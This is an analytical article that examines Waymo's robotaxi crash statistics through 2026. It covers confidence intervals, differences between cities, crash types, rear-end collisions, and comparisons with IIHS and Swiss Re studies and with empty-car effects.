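With only three serious crashes, luck could have changed the result considerably. Statisticians usually model counts of rare, independent events with a Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count for a given true average. An exact 95% confidence interval works backwards from the count to find the lowest and highest true averages that are reasonably compatible with three crashes.

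At the upper limit, λ is an average so high that three or fewer crashes would happen only 2.5% of the time:

e^−λ × (1 + λ + λ²/2 + λ³/6) = 0.025, which gives λ ≈ 8.8

At the lower limit, λ is so low that three or more crashes would happen only 2.5% of the time:

1 − e^−λ × (1 + λ + λ²/2) = 0.025, which gives λ ≈ 0.6

Human drivers would have had about 58 such crashes over the same distance. The upper limit is 8.8 ÷ 58, or 15% of the human number, and the lower limit is about 1%. Waymo's true reduction in serious crashes is therefore probably between 85% and 99%. In its September announcement, Waymo also described the result as "20x fewer" crashes. That multiple is much less precise than it looks, because the same interval runs from about 7 times fewer to more than 90 times fewer.

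The estimates for the other outcomes are far more certain because Waymo has had more of those crashes. The interval for 183 any-injury crashes runs from 157 to about 212, or a reduction of 79% to 85%. For 80 airbag crashes, the reduction is between 77% and 85%. Waymo uses a slightly different method for its published percentages, but the results are nearly the same because the human benchmark is so large. None of these ranges includes the uncertainty about the benchmark.

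The calculation also shows that a 100% reduction in a single city can be weak evidence, because zero crashes is compatible with a true average of up to 3.7. In Los Angeles, where human drivers would have had about 10 serious crashes, the reduction is at least 63%. In Atlanta they would have had only about 1.9, and an average human driver would have had a 15% chance of covering the same miles without one, so Waymo's record there does not yet show that it is safer.

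People sometimes object that 271 million miles is tiny compared with the trillions that Americans drive each year. That matters less than it seems, because the smaller of the two crash counts sets the precision. For a ratio of two crash rates, the relative standard error (its typical random error as a share of the ratio) is approximately:

√(1 ÷ Waymo crashes + 1 ÷ human crashes)

With 3 Waymo crashes, the error is about 58% whether the benchmark has 1,000 human crashes or a million. With 183 Waymo crashes, it falls to about 8% with the smaller benchmark and 7% with the larger. Waymo illustrates the limited effect of adding human data with an early airbag result based on 71.1 million miles. It kept its own crashes and miles fixed and varied the number of human miles. Beyond 100 million human miles, the confidence interval hardly changed.

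More precise estimates of serious injuries will require more Waymo driving. At the current crash rate, halving the relative error would take about 12 serious crashes, or over a billion miles.

### Why Los Angeles looks weaker

Los Angeles has the smallest reduction in any-injury crashes, at 65%. The confidence interval, based on 58 crashes there, is 55% to 74%, compared with 87% to 93% in San Francisco, so chance does not explain the difference between the two cities.

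Most of that difference comes from the human benchmark, which is 63% lower in Los Angeles than in San Francisco. Waymo's own injury-crash rate is about 30% higher in Los Angeles. If human drivers in Los Angeles crashed as often as those in San Francisco, Waymo's Los Angeles rate would be an 87% reduction.

Human drivers have 28% more injury crashes per mile in Los Angeles than in Phoenix, but Waymo has 53% more. Something about Los Angeles seems to cause more injury crashes involving Waymos than the difference in human crash rates would explain.

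These crashes do not appear to be severe. In 67.1 million miles in Los Angeles, Waymo had no serious-injury-or-worse crashes, and its own airbags never deployed. Average human drivers would have had about 67 crashes in which their own airbags deployed. Waymo had 77% fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbags deployed than the human benchmark, the same reduction as in Phoenix. But it had three injury crashes in Los Angeles for every airbag crash, compared with fewer than two in Phoenix. This suggests more low-speed collisions in which somebody reported a minor injury. Dense, slow traffic could cause that, and so could people being more willing to report minor injuries. Los Angeles police might also record fewer minor injuries than police elsewhere, which would make the human benchmark too low. The published totals aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

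*Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, October 2026) reported that Waymo's crashes in the city had tripled as its fleet grew, while the rate per mile fell and most of the crashes were minor. Waymo's cumulative any-injury rate in Los Angeles also fell, from 0.90 per million miles through December 2025 to 0.86 through June 2026, even though its mileage there rose by 77% in those six months.

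### What the latest quarter adds

The cumulative rates combine every version of Waymo's software and hardware since September 2020. Waymo argues that splitting the miles into smaller groups would make the results less certain, and that researchers have long pooled different manufacturers' versions of systems such as automatic emergency braking. It also notes that recent miles make up a growing share of the total. More than a third of the 271.3 million miles were added in the two releases after December 2025.

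The cumulative totals respond slowly to changes in the crash rate. If a faulty software update had doubled Waymo's injury-crash rate from April to June 2026, its cars would have had about 72 any-injury crashes in those three months instead of the 36 expected at their earlier rate. The cumulative reduction would have fallen only from 82% to 78%, which a reader could easily mistake for random variation.

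Subtracting the March release from the June release isolates the quarter:

| Area | Million miles, April–June 2026 | Any-injury crashes | Rate for the quarter | Rate for all earlier miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 15.3 | 11 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| San Francisco | 15.3 | 8 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Phoenix | 11.6 | 6 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Austin | 5.3 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| Atlanta | 3.2 | 2 | 0.62 | 0.93 |
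| All areas | 50.7 | 27 | 0.53 | 0.71 |

The quarterly rate was lower than the earlier rate in all five areas. But the interval for 27 crashes runs from 18 to 39, or 0.35 to 0.77 per million miles, which includes the earlier rate of 0.71. The cars may have improved, driven on easier roads, or had fewer crashes by chance. Airbag crashes changed little, with 14 in the quarter, or 0.28 per million miles, compared with 0.30 before. Waymo also sometimes reclassifies older crashes, and because the quarterly figures are calculated by subtraction, those revisions are counted in the latest quarter.

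Waymo's reduction in crashes against the benchmark was similar in this quarter to the rest of its record. The expected number of any-injury crashes rose by 161 between the two releases, while Waymo's actual number rose by 27, which is 83% less. Waymo prevented fewer crashes per mile than before because the added miles had a lower benchmark crash rate. In June Waymo estimated that its cars were preventing about 13 injury crashes a week, but the difference between the two releases works out to about 10 a week for April to June.

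Only California data is available for the months after June. Waymo reported 201 collisions to the state's Public Utilities Commission for July to September 2026, down from 291 in the previous quarter, according to Hubbard. The rate fell from about 10 per million miles to 6.0, the lowest in the seven quarters for which the commission has published such data. These collisions include any contact, however slight, and there is no comparable human rate. A larger share of driving without passengers may explain part of the fall per mile, but collisions per ride also fell, by about 29%.

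### Did 841 people avoid injury?

In its September announcement, Waymo called the data "unequivocal" and said that "at least 841 people" had avoided injuries in traffic crashes. According to a footnote, the figure is the estimated number of injury-causing crashes avoided, and Waymo assumed at least one injured person in each. Some press coverage also confused injuries with crashes. Loupia (2026), *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, reports 841 avoided injuries in the headline but 841 fewer injury crashes in the summary.

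Federal crash reports record the worst injury in a crash but not the number of people hurt, so Waymo says it can't calculate a rate of injured people per mile. It assumes one injured person per crash, which undercounts the people hurt in human drivers' crashes because some injure several people. The assumption could overstate Waymo's benefit only if its crashes injured many more people each than human drivers' crashes did. For example, if human drivers' crashes injured 1.3 people on average, Waymo's would have to injure about 2.7 before the number of people spared injury fell below 841.

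The words "at least" are harder to justify for the number of crashes avoided, because 841 is a central estimate, not a minimum. Random variation in Waymo's count alone gives a range of about 810 to 870. The correction for unreported human crashes has a larger effect. Without it, the expected number of human crashes falls from 1,024 to about 696 and the number avoided falls to about 510, although omitting the correction biases the comparison against Waymo.

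The claim also assumes that every Waymo mile replaced a mile of average human driving. Some of Waymo's passengers would otherwise have taken a bus, walked or stayed at home. In California, Waymo's cars had no passenger for 41% of their miles from April to June 2026 and 48% from July to September, according to Hubbard's figures. People driving their own cars would not have driven those empty miles, though human taxi drivers would have driven some of them, because taxis also travel empty between fares.

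A simple formula shows the effect. If only a share *s* of Waymo's miles replaced human driving, then:

injury crashes avoided = *s* × 1,024 − 183

If every Waymo mile replaced a mile of human driving, the cars have prevented 841 injuries. If 41% of the miles replaced no human driving, they have prevented about 420. The number falls to zero only if Waymo's miles replaced less than 18% as many human miles, so the cars have very likely prevented injuries on balance. It is much less clear that they have prevented as many as 841.

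A Waymo mile carries about 18% of the injury-crash risk of a human mile, so it would take more than five Waymo miles to cancel the benefit of replacing one human mile. Waymo makes an arithmetic error that understates its case when it answers the objection about extra driving. It states that its service would have to increase total driving by more than 80% to cause a net increase in crashes.

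## Which kinds of crash fall and which remain

Waymo's 82% reduction in any-injury crashes varies widely by crash type. Its cars have almost no intersection or single-vehicle injury crashes, but they have about half as many front-to-rear injury crashes as human drivers. Waymo sorts each crash into one of 11 types and compares the count for each type with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same 271.3 million miles.

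### The eleven types

The table covers data through June 2026. Each cell gives the number expected from human drivers, then Waymo's number. A dash means there is no separate figure for that crash type.

| Crash type | What happens | Any-injury crashes | Airbag crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | Vehicles on crossing or turning paths collide | 404 vs 15 (96% fewer) | 241 vs 12 (95% fewer) |
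| Front-to-rear | The front of one vehicle hits the back of another | 169 vs 88 (48% fewer) | 57 vs 34 (41% fewer) |
| Pedestrian | A vehicle and a pedestrian collide | 93 vs 7 (93% fewer) | – |
| Single-vehicle | A vehicle hits an object or leaves the road | 72 vs 2 (97% fewer) | 54 vs 0 (100% fewer) |
| Lateral | Vehicles going the same way collide side to side | 68 vs 12 (82% fewer) | 23 vs 3 (87% fewer) |
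| Cyclist | A vehicle and a cyclist collide | 65 vs 9 (86% fewer) | – |
| Secondary | An earlier collision leads to this one | 55 vs 23 (59% fewer) | 30 vs 19 (not significant) |
| Motorcycle | A vehicle and a motorcycle collide | 43 vs 8 (82% fewer) | – |
| Head-on | Vehicles going opposite ways collide | – | 13 vs 9 (not significant) |
| Backing | A reversing vehicle hits another | – | – |
| All others | Anything else | 20 vs 3 (85% fewer) | 9 vs 2 (79% fewer) |

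Intersection crashes make up the largest share of the injury crashes that Waymo estimates its cars avoided, at 389 of 841, or 46%. Waymo's cars had 24 pedestrian, cyclist and motorcycle crashes combined, where human drivers would have had 201. All nine injury reductions in the table are statistically significant, but some are based on few crashes, so their size is less certain. By the Poisson method, the true reduction is between 94% and 98% for intersection crashes and between 63% and 92% for motorcycle crashes.

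The nine types with injury figures account for 167 of Waymo's 183 crashes. The other 16 were presumably head-on and backing crashes, compared with about 35 expected from human drivers. That would be a reduction of roughly half, much less than for most other types.

Waymo had nine head-on crashes with an airbag deployment where human drivers would have had 13, a difference that could easily be chance. It had 19 secondary crashes with an airbag deployment against 30 for human drivers, a difference that just misses statistical significance. A car's own good driving probably helps least with these two types, because they often begin when another vehicle crosses the centre line or hits someone else first.

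### What in the driving could explain the pattern

A single-vehicle crash can happen without another driver making a mistake. Common causes among human drivers are speed, alcohol, tiredness and distraction. Waymo designs its cars to follow the speed limit, and alcohol and tiredness don't affect software. The drop from 72 expected injury crashes to two fits that explanation. The drop can't be explained by cars driving empty, with nobody inside to be injured, because airbags also deploy in empty cars and Waymo had no single-vehicle airbag crashes.

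Suppose that one driver's mistake causes each two-car crash at an intersection. A driver who never made such a mistake, but never avoided a crash caused by someone else's, would have half as many of these crashes as average. Waymo has 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections, so obeying signals can't be the whole explanation. Its cars must also avoid most of the collisions that other drivers' mistakes would cause, or slow down enough to prevent injuries. Sensors that cover every direction at once would help with that, and with detecting pedestrians and cyclists.

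The crash counts can't show which of these features matters most. They also can't rule out another explanation, that the routing software avoids difficult turns. Location weighting accounts for where in the city Waymo drives, but not for how many left turns its cars make across oncoming traffic.

An outside study found a similar pattern with smaller reductions. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), written for IIHS, compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with police-reported human crashes in the same metropolitan areas. It included damage-only crashes if a reasonable person would have reported them to the police. Single-vehicle crashes were 85% less frequent, and side-impact and angle crashes were 61% less frequent, well below Waymo's 96% reduction for intersection injuries. Waymo's cars may still have minor collisions at intersections but few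 severe ones, although the two studies also use different benchmarks and crash categories.

Teoh and colleagues found no reduction in crashes with cyclists. Waymo had three, where human drivers would have had about 2.5, and the confidence interval runs from 62% fewer to nearly four times as many. With so few crashes, this result neither contradicts nor supports Waymo's 86% reduction.

### Who hits whom

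Front-to-rear crashes are 48% of Waymo's injury crashes but 17% of those expected from human drivers. Their share is so high mainly because the other types have fallen so much. Excluding front-to-rear crashes, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be 89%. The share has been stable. Through December 2025, Waymo had 57 front-to-rear injury crashes, 47% of its total, against 102 expected from human drivers. It had 31 more over the next 100 million miles, against 67 expected.

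Without the correction for unreported crashes, the benchmark drops from 169 to about 115, and the reduction shrinks from 48% to 23%. The airbag comparison, which has no such correction, gives a 41% reduction.

In a two-car front-to-rear crash, one car strikes and the other is struck, so human drivers as a group are in each role equally often. Waymo's cars are nearly always the ones struck. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) already described this pattern. In 15 of the 16 front-to-rear crashes it lists, 14 of them actual and two simulated, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. In eight of the actual crashes, the Waymo had stopped for a signal or sign, or was slowing gradually for a signal, a sign or traffic.

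Newer evidence is consistent with this. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews federal reports of 78 driverless Waymo crashes that caused an injury or an airbag deployment between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026. Another vehicle rear-ended the Waymo in 48 of them, and no Waymo rear-ended another vehicle. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymos rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often per mile than human drivers did, although this estimate rests on only two such crashes. By comparison, Waymo states that automatic emergency braking prevents about half of the crashes in which a car rear-ends another.

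A crash in Scottsdale, Arizona, in June 2026 shows how severe these collisions can be. At 2:53 am, a Waymo was waiting at a red light in a left-turn lane when a fast-moving SUV crossed two lanes and hit its right rear side. The SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries, according to Waymo's federal report, reproduced in The Machine Record, a public register of robot incidents. Yet Waymo's count of serious-injury-or-worse crashes stayed at three in the release that covers June. The police may have graded the injury as less than incapacitating. If not, Waymo was probably still waiting for their report.

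On 16 November 2026, an oncoming vehicle hit one of two Waymos waiting at an intersection in Phoenix and pushed it into the other. Wong's (2026) *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3* reported that three people were injured, one of them critically. The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection* reported that the critically injured person was the driver of the vehicle that hit the Waymo, and that police said speed may have contributed. Because Waymo's rates count crashed vehicles, this one event will probably add two to its any-injury total. Neither is likely to count as front-to-rear, because the first Waymo had a head-on crash and the second had a secondary crash.

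### A comparison that needs no mileage

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, November 2026) compares the mix of crash types instead of crash rates, so it covers even the companies that don't disclose their mileage. For example, if turning crashes make up 15 of every 100 human crashes and 5 of every 100 automated ones, the ratio of the two shares is 0.33, whatever the mileage. However, the mix can't show which group crashes more often.

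Jang started with 3,773 federal filings from all companies. Removing duplicates, crashes off public roads and crashes without the automation engaged left 2,450 distinct incidents from 2021 to 2026. The human data come from a national sample of police-reported crashes that ends in 2024, so Jang compared only the 828 incidents from 2021 to 2024. Of these, 576 involved driverless cars, including cars listed as having a remote operator, which was how Cruise filed its reports. Excluding incidents with a remote operator listed leaves 456, all but one of them Waymo's.

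Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model, classified each crash by type based on the company's account of it. Its classification matched the coded fields on the federal form in 74% of the cases where those fields allow a check.

Jang tried two ways of removing crashes too minor for a police report. One was a severity threshold, which required an injury of at least "suspected minor" grade, a tow or an airbag deployment. The other was a reasonable-person test like the one Teoh and colleagues used. Different treatments of towing and of doubtful cases produced five definitions in all. Jang also reweighted the human crashes to resemble the conditions in which automated cars drive. Only two differences in the mix held up every time:

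| Crash type | Share relative to human crashes, all driverless cars | The same, almost all Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| One vehicle turns across another's path | 0.23 to 0.46 | 0.09 to 0.32 |
| Single-vehicle | 0.19 to 0.56 | 0.16 to 0.42 |

The single-vehicle result is firmer than the turning-crash result. The model found all 59 crashes recorded as single-vehicle on the federal form and wrongly added some others, so its errors make the difference look smaller than it is. The form can't be used to check the turning crashes in the same way. Missed crashes alone could explain that gap only if the model had missed more than half of the turning crashes, which seems unlikely. But when Jang used the form's record of each vehicle's movements instead of the model's labels, the gap did not hold up against the reweighted human crashes.

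Both findings fit Waymo's own results, because a crash type that falls by more than the average makes up a smaller share of the total.

Jang found that in front-to-rear crashes above the severity threshold, driverless cars struck another vehicle about once for every eight times another vehicle hit them from behind. That is a ratio of 0.121 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.23), compared with 1.0 for human drivers. Under the other definitions, the ratio ranged from 0.077 to 0.150. Without Waymo it was 0.143, but so few crashes remained that the interval runs from 0 to 0.45.

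Jang had good reason to base this ratio on the form's record of which parts of the vehicles touched. That record showed the automated car as the striking vehicle in 26 crashes, but the language model, using the companies' accounts, classified it that way in only seven of them. The companies' wording apparently makes their cars seem less active in collisions than they were. This is a problem for any analysis that relies on those accounts, as Understanding AI's did.

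### Does abrupt braking invite these crashes?

Drivers don't expect the car in front to stop for no visible reason. If Waymo's cars brake harder or stop more unexpectedly than people do, they could be helping to cause some of the crashes that are blamed on other drivers.

The 0.121 ratio doesn't show whether Waymo's cars get hit more often than they should, because it assumes that the number of times other vehicles hit a car depends only on how much that car is on the road. If abrupt braking doubled the hits from behind, the ratio would halve, even though the car struck others just as often as before. Correcting for such a doubling would raise the ratio to 0.24, which is still only a quarter of the human figure, so Waymo's cars almost certainly run into others less often than human drivers do.

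Jang acknowledges this assumption but sees no sign of the bias in the data. In front-to-rear crashes, the automated car was stationary at impact 52% of the time, compared with 65% for human-driven cars. This is weak evidence against the bias, because a car that brakes abruptly in moving traffic will often still be rolling when the next car hits it, so abrupt braking could also produce a lower share of stationary cars. The difference is much larger in sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, where the automated car was stationary 65% of the time and the human-driven car 6%.

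A better test is how often other vehicles hit Waymos from behind per mile. Waymo doesn't publish that rate, but its totals allow a rough estimate if we assume that half of the human-driven vehicles in front-to-rear crashes were in front, and that Waymos were in front in eight out of nine of their front-to-rear crashes, as Jang's ratio implies. The last row gives Teoh and colleagues' direct measurement.

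| Crashes in which another vehicle hits the car from behind | Human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury, with underreporting correction | about 84 | about 78 | 7% fewer |
| Any injury, police reports only | about 57 | about 78 | 37% more |
| Airbag in any vehicle | about 28 | about 30 | 6% more |
| Police-reportable, two vehicles, per million miles | 0.43 | 0.26 | 40% fewer |

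The estimates are rough, partly because crashes with three or more vehicles don't split neatly in half. The only large increase comes from comparing nearly all of Waymo's injury crashes with only the human crashes that police recorded. The 40% reduction isn't statistically significant, since its confidence interval runs from 65% fewer crashes to 3% more. Overall, other drivers seem to hit Waymos from behind about as often as they hit other vehicles.

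The injury rows may make Waymo look slightly safer than it is, because people in the car in front are often the ones hurt and many Waymos carry nobody. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the gap in how often driverless and human crashes cause injuries. The airbag row avoids this problem and shows no clear difference from human drivers.

An average rate could still include some crashes that a smoother driver would have avoided. Of the 48 hits from behind that Understanding AI examined, 24 happened while the Waymo was stopped at a stop sign or traffic light, and in another a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles. Abrupt braking probably did not cause most of those 25. In the other 23, the Waymo was moving (13), yielding (six), or stopped to pick up or drop off a passenger (four).

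In two of the 48 crashes, the Waymo may have braked for something that wasn't there. In one, it stopped after detecting a "potential nearby emergency vehicle", and in the other it started to move, then stopped and turned on its hazard lights for no stated reason. Understanding AI separately lists a third case, in which a Waymo in Phoenix braked for a dog and another vehicle hit it from behind. The companies' accounts may understate how often this happens, and outsiders don't have the sensor data showing how hard the cars braked.

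Even on a pessimistic reading, Waymo's caution doesn't cancel its safety benefit. Of the 78 crashes that Understanding AI examined, 23 (29%) happened while the Waymo was moving, yielding or at a pick-up or drop-off. If better driving could have prevented the same share of all Waymo's injury crashes, its reduction in injury crashes would be about 87% instead of 82%.

Waymo replies that its results already include the risk of stopping unexpectedly, because they count every crash in which another vehicle hits a stopped Waymo. The human benchmark also includes crashes with stopped vehicles. This is a good answer to the claim that such crashes cancel out the overall benefit, but it doesn't show that the stops were necessary, and it doesn't cover crashes that a Waymo causes without being hit.

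In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that wasn't cleared for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right lane just past an entrance ramp. Four vehicles got around it safely. After more than two minutes, an SUV steered around it and hit a pickup truck in the next lane. The truck broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain, according to Understanding AI. Waymo's injury rate omits the crash because nothing touched the Waymo vehicle.

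## Checks by insurers and outside researchers

Waymo's own researchers chose the human benchmark, sorted the crashes and calculated the reductions. In the most thorough outside check, an IIHS study from July 2026, Teoh and colleagues found that driverless Waymos had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. Swiss Re, which sells insurance to other insurers, found larger reductions in liability claims, but did that research with Waymo.

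### How IIHS sorted the crashes

Teoh and two colleagues sorted 736 crashes from all companies between July 2021 and December 2024. They read the company's account of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side.

An airbag deployment always counted as a yes. If someone complained of pain but left the scene, the answer was probably no. At least two of the three had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion. They answered yes for 80 crashes, maybe for 79 and no for 577. They then counted every maybe, which makes the automated cars look worse.

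Waymo's driverless cars had 372 of the 736 crashes, and the researchers counted 64 of those. Over about 50 million miles, that is 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 crashed vehicles per million miles on roads other than freeways. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from 60% to 75%, but it covers only chance. The researchers' judgement matters far more:

| Driverless Waymo crashes counted | Number | Rate per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
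|---|---|---|---|
| Only "yes" | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |
| "Yes" and "maybe", as in the study | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| Every reported crash | 372 | 7.45 | 83% higher |

Waymo's crash rate would equal the human rate only if the researchers had wrongly excluded 139 of the 308 Waymo crashes they left out. That seems unlikely, though they may have wrongly excluded some. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a language model applied a similar test and put 26.8% of the crashes in the yes or maybe groups, compared with 21.6% in the IIHS study. If Waymo's count rose in the same proportion, its crash rate would be 61% below the human rate.

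Teoh and colleagues also found police involvement recorded in the federal reports for 68% of the yes crashes, 42% of the maybes and 16% of the noes. They conclude that their sorting was consistent and that it probably overstates how many crashes reached the police. The second conclusion is doubtful, because those percentages imply that the police were involved in about 180 of the 736 crashes, more than the 159 they counted. If the percentages hold for Waymo's driverless cars, counting crashes with police involvement would give a reduction of about 59%.

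The companies' accounts are a weak basis for sorting crashes this way. Nearly all contain redactions, and some are blank. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, 18% of crashes with an airbag deployment looked too minor to report because the account never mentioned the airbag. Teoh and colleagues avoided that error by checking the airbag entry on the federal form.

### Results by city

| Area | Million Waymo miles | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate vs human rate | All crashes | Injury crashes |
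|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 vs 4.63 | 76% lower | 81% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 vs 2.40 | 35% lower | 75% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 vs 4.01 | 71% lower | 78% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 vs 3.48 | 4% higher | No Waymo crashes |
| All areas | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 vs 4.06 | 68% lower | 81% lower |

The Austin result is based on two crashes, too few to show whether Waymo's crash rate there is lower or higher than that of human drivers. The Poisson method gives a range from 87% lower to nearly four times as high.

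The injury result is based on 14 Waymo crashes, with a confidence interval of 68% to 89% lower. Another seven Waymo crashes involved injuries of unknown severity. Counting all such crashes as injury crashes, for both Waymo and human drivers, would reduce the difference to 75%. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports Waymo's claim that its robotaxis are "more than 10 times safer than the average human driver". Waymo's figures support that multiple for serious injuries, but an 81% reduction means only about five times fewer injury crashes.

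The combined human rate weights each area by how much people drive there, so Los Angeles counts for much more than it does in Waymo's mileage. Weighting by Waymo's miles instead lowers the human rate from 4.06 to 3.84 and the reduction from 68% to 67%.

A larger concern is that the human figures cover whole urban areas, including fast suburban roads. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. About a fifth of the human crashes, but none of Waymo's, were on roads with a limit above 45 mph. Waymo's cars probably did more of their driving on slow streets, where collisions tend to be less severe, so the injury comparison may be biased in Waymo's favor. The researchers couldn't adjust for this because nobody publishes mileage by speed limit.

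### Why San Francisco looks so different

Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco, while the IIHS study found a 75% reduction. The IIHS figure is 35% when crashes that only damaged property are included.

Most of the remaining difference comes from the area used for the human benchmark. Waymo drove mainly in San Francisco County during the study period, but Teoh and colleagues compared it with an urban area that includes Oakland and other nearby cities. In 2022, human drivers in that wider area had 1.39 police-reported injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's researchers put the rate in San Francisco County at 3.98, almost three times as high. Waymo's injury-crash rate in the IIHS study, 0.31, is 92% below the county's.

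Waymo then raises its benchmark further by correcting for underreporting and weighting by location, while IIHS makes neither adjustment. Waymo's crash count is also broader, because it includes every alleged injury, even a complaint of pain from someone who then leaves.

Gaps in California's records of damage-only crashes, which IIHS's Waymo count doesn't have, also make the 35% look too low. In the San Francisco area, 53% of the human-driven vehicles in recorded crashes were in injury crashes, compared with 29% in Phoenix. Part of that difference comes from Arizona's lower reporting threshold of $300.

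The studies also cover different periods. The IIHS study covered 16 million Waymo miles in San Francisco, 13.5 million of them in 2024, while Waymo's current figures include 82.4 million. The official estimate of human driving in the area jumped by 29% in 2024 even though recorded crashes fell slightly. Teoh and colleagues suspect a data error or a change in state reporting. Waymo's 2024 rate was 31% below the human rate for that year, but it would have been 48% below the human rate for 2023. In Phoenix, the estimate of human driving fell by 18% in 2024, which made Waymo look better there.

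Waymo's narrower benchmark matches San Francisco itself better than the wider area IIHS used. IIHS chose that area because its boundaries are easy to define and the federal government publishes mileage for it. Waymo had fewer crashes even on this unfavourable comparison, but it had only 25, so the true reduction could be anywhere from 4% to 58%.

### What insurance claims measure

A count of third-party liability claims measures how often people seek compensation from the insurer of a driver they hold responsible for injuring them or damaging their car. If a car runs into a Waymo stopped at a red light, the claim normally goes to the other driver's insurer and doesn't count against Waymo. Claims also don't depend on whether anyone called the police.

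Swiss Re and Waymo began their research partnership in 2022. Waymo (2023) described their initial study as the first to use liability claims to compare autonomous and human drivers. The study covered 3.8 million driverless miles. For the human benchmark, the researchers used more than 600,000 claims from 125 billion miles of private driving, matched to Waymo's service areas by zip code.

The larger study, *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?*, covers 25.3 million driverless miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues counted nine property-damage claims and two injury claims against Waymo. They compared these with claims against all human-driven cars and against newer cars with modern driver assistance, such as automatic emergency braking. The expected numbers below are calculated from the published percentages.

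| Type of claim | Waymo | Expected, all cars | Reduction | Expected, newer cars | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | about 75 | 88% | about 64 | 86% |
| Bodily injury | 2 | about 25 | 92% | about 20 | 90% |

The comparison with newer human-driven cars answers much of the objection that Waymo compares its new cars with old ones. Those newer cars had roughly a seventh fewer property-damage claims and a fifth fewer injury claims than the average car, a small improvement compared with Waymo's. The injury estimate is imprecise because it is based on two Waymo injury claims. The Poisson range for the reduction against newer cars is about 64% to 99%.

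Waymo's record should look better on claims than on crashes, because other drivers cause most of its crashes. Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo was, or may have been, the main contributor in only 10 of its 64 driverless crashes. That is 0.20 such crashes per million miles. If human drivers are mainly responsible for about half of their crashes, their rate is about 2.0, and Waymo's is 90% lower. This rough estimate is close to Swiss Re's 88%, even though it comes from different records.

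Recent claims data may be incomplete because injury claims can arrive long after a crash. Matching by zip code can also be imprecise, since a suburban commuter's crash in the city centre may count towards the suburb's claims. Insurance pricing normally assumes that people drive near where they live, as Jang points out, but robotaxis don't fit that assumption.

Waymo's involvement is the main reason for caution. Four of the six authors, Gode, Scanlon, Chen and Victor, are Waymo researchers who also wrote Waymo's crash-rate studies. Gode, Chen and Victor co-wrote the study of 3.8 million miles, which appeared in the journal *Heliyon* in 2024. The researchers had sent the larger study to a journal by January 2025, according to CleanTechnica (2025), but in July 2026 Teoh and colleagues still listed it as a Waymo publication. Waymo cited the larger study in testimony to the US Senate in February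 2026. It covers less than a tenth of Waymo's current total mileage.

### Crashes with nobody in the car

Many Waymo crashes happen with no passenger aboard. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 driverless Waymo crashes, or 48%, involved an empty car. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* gives 52% for driverless crashes across all companies. Hawkins (2026) reported in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a US road-safety lobby group, puts the share for Waymo at 45%.

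In a February 2026 letter to the Senate Commerce Committee, the group's president, Cathy Chase, argued that empty cars lower the injury rate however well the software drives. The IIHS data support the first part of that argument. Of the empty Waymos that crashed, 81% were in crashes that only damaged property, compared with 55% of those carrying passengers.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* estimates how much empty driverless cars widen the gap in injury rates. Among crashes serious enough to compare, 28% of those involving driverless cars injured someone, against 66% of those involving human drivers. For driverless cars with passengers, the share was 44%. Excluding empty cars therefore narrows the gap from 37.5 percentage points to 21.8, a 42% reduction.

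That doesn't mean empty cars explain 42% of Waymo's lower injury-crash rate. The estimate concerns how often a crash injures someone once it has happened, while most of Waymo's advantage comes from having fewer crashes in the first place:

injury crashes per mile = crashes per mile × share of crashes that injure someone

In the IIHS study, multiplying the crash rate by the share of crashes that caused injuries gives an injury-crash rate of 0.28 for Waymo (1.28 × 22%) and 1.49 for human drivers (4.06 × 37%), so Waymo's rate is 81% lower. If empty cars explain 42% of the difference between those shares, Waymo's share would have been about 28% with passengers in every car. Its injury-crash rate would then have been 0.36, which is 76% below the human rate. Even if empty cars explained the whole difference, Waymo's rate would still be 68% lower.

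A harsher adjustment applies the injury rate in crashes of occupied cars to all of Waymo's crashes. That would raise the share of crashes with injuries from 28% to 44% and the number of injury crashes by 56%, reducing Waymo's own figure of an 82% reduction to about 72%. This estimate is rough because cars carrying passengers may travel at different times, at different speeds and on different roads from cars driving to their next pick-up.

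Chase's group also argued that rear and passenger-side airbags often don't deploy when a car is empty. Waymo replied that its airbags deploy even in empty cars. That makes its 82% reduction in airbag crashes the best answer to the objection. Waymo also points out that an empty car can still injure pedestrians, cyclists and people in other vehicles.

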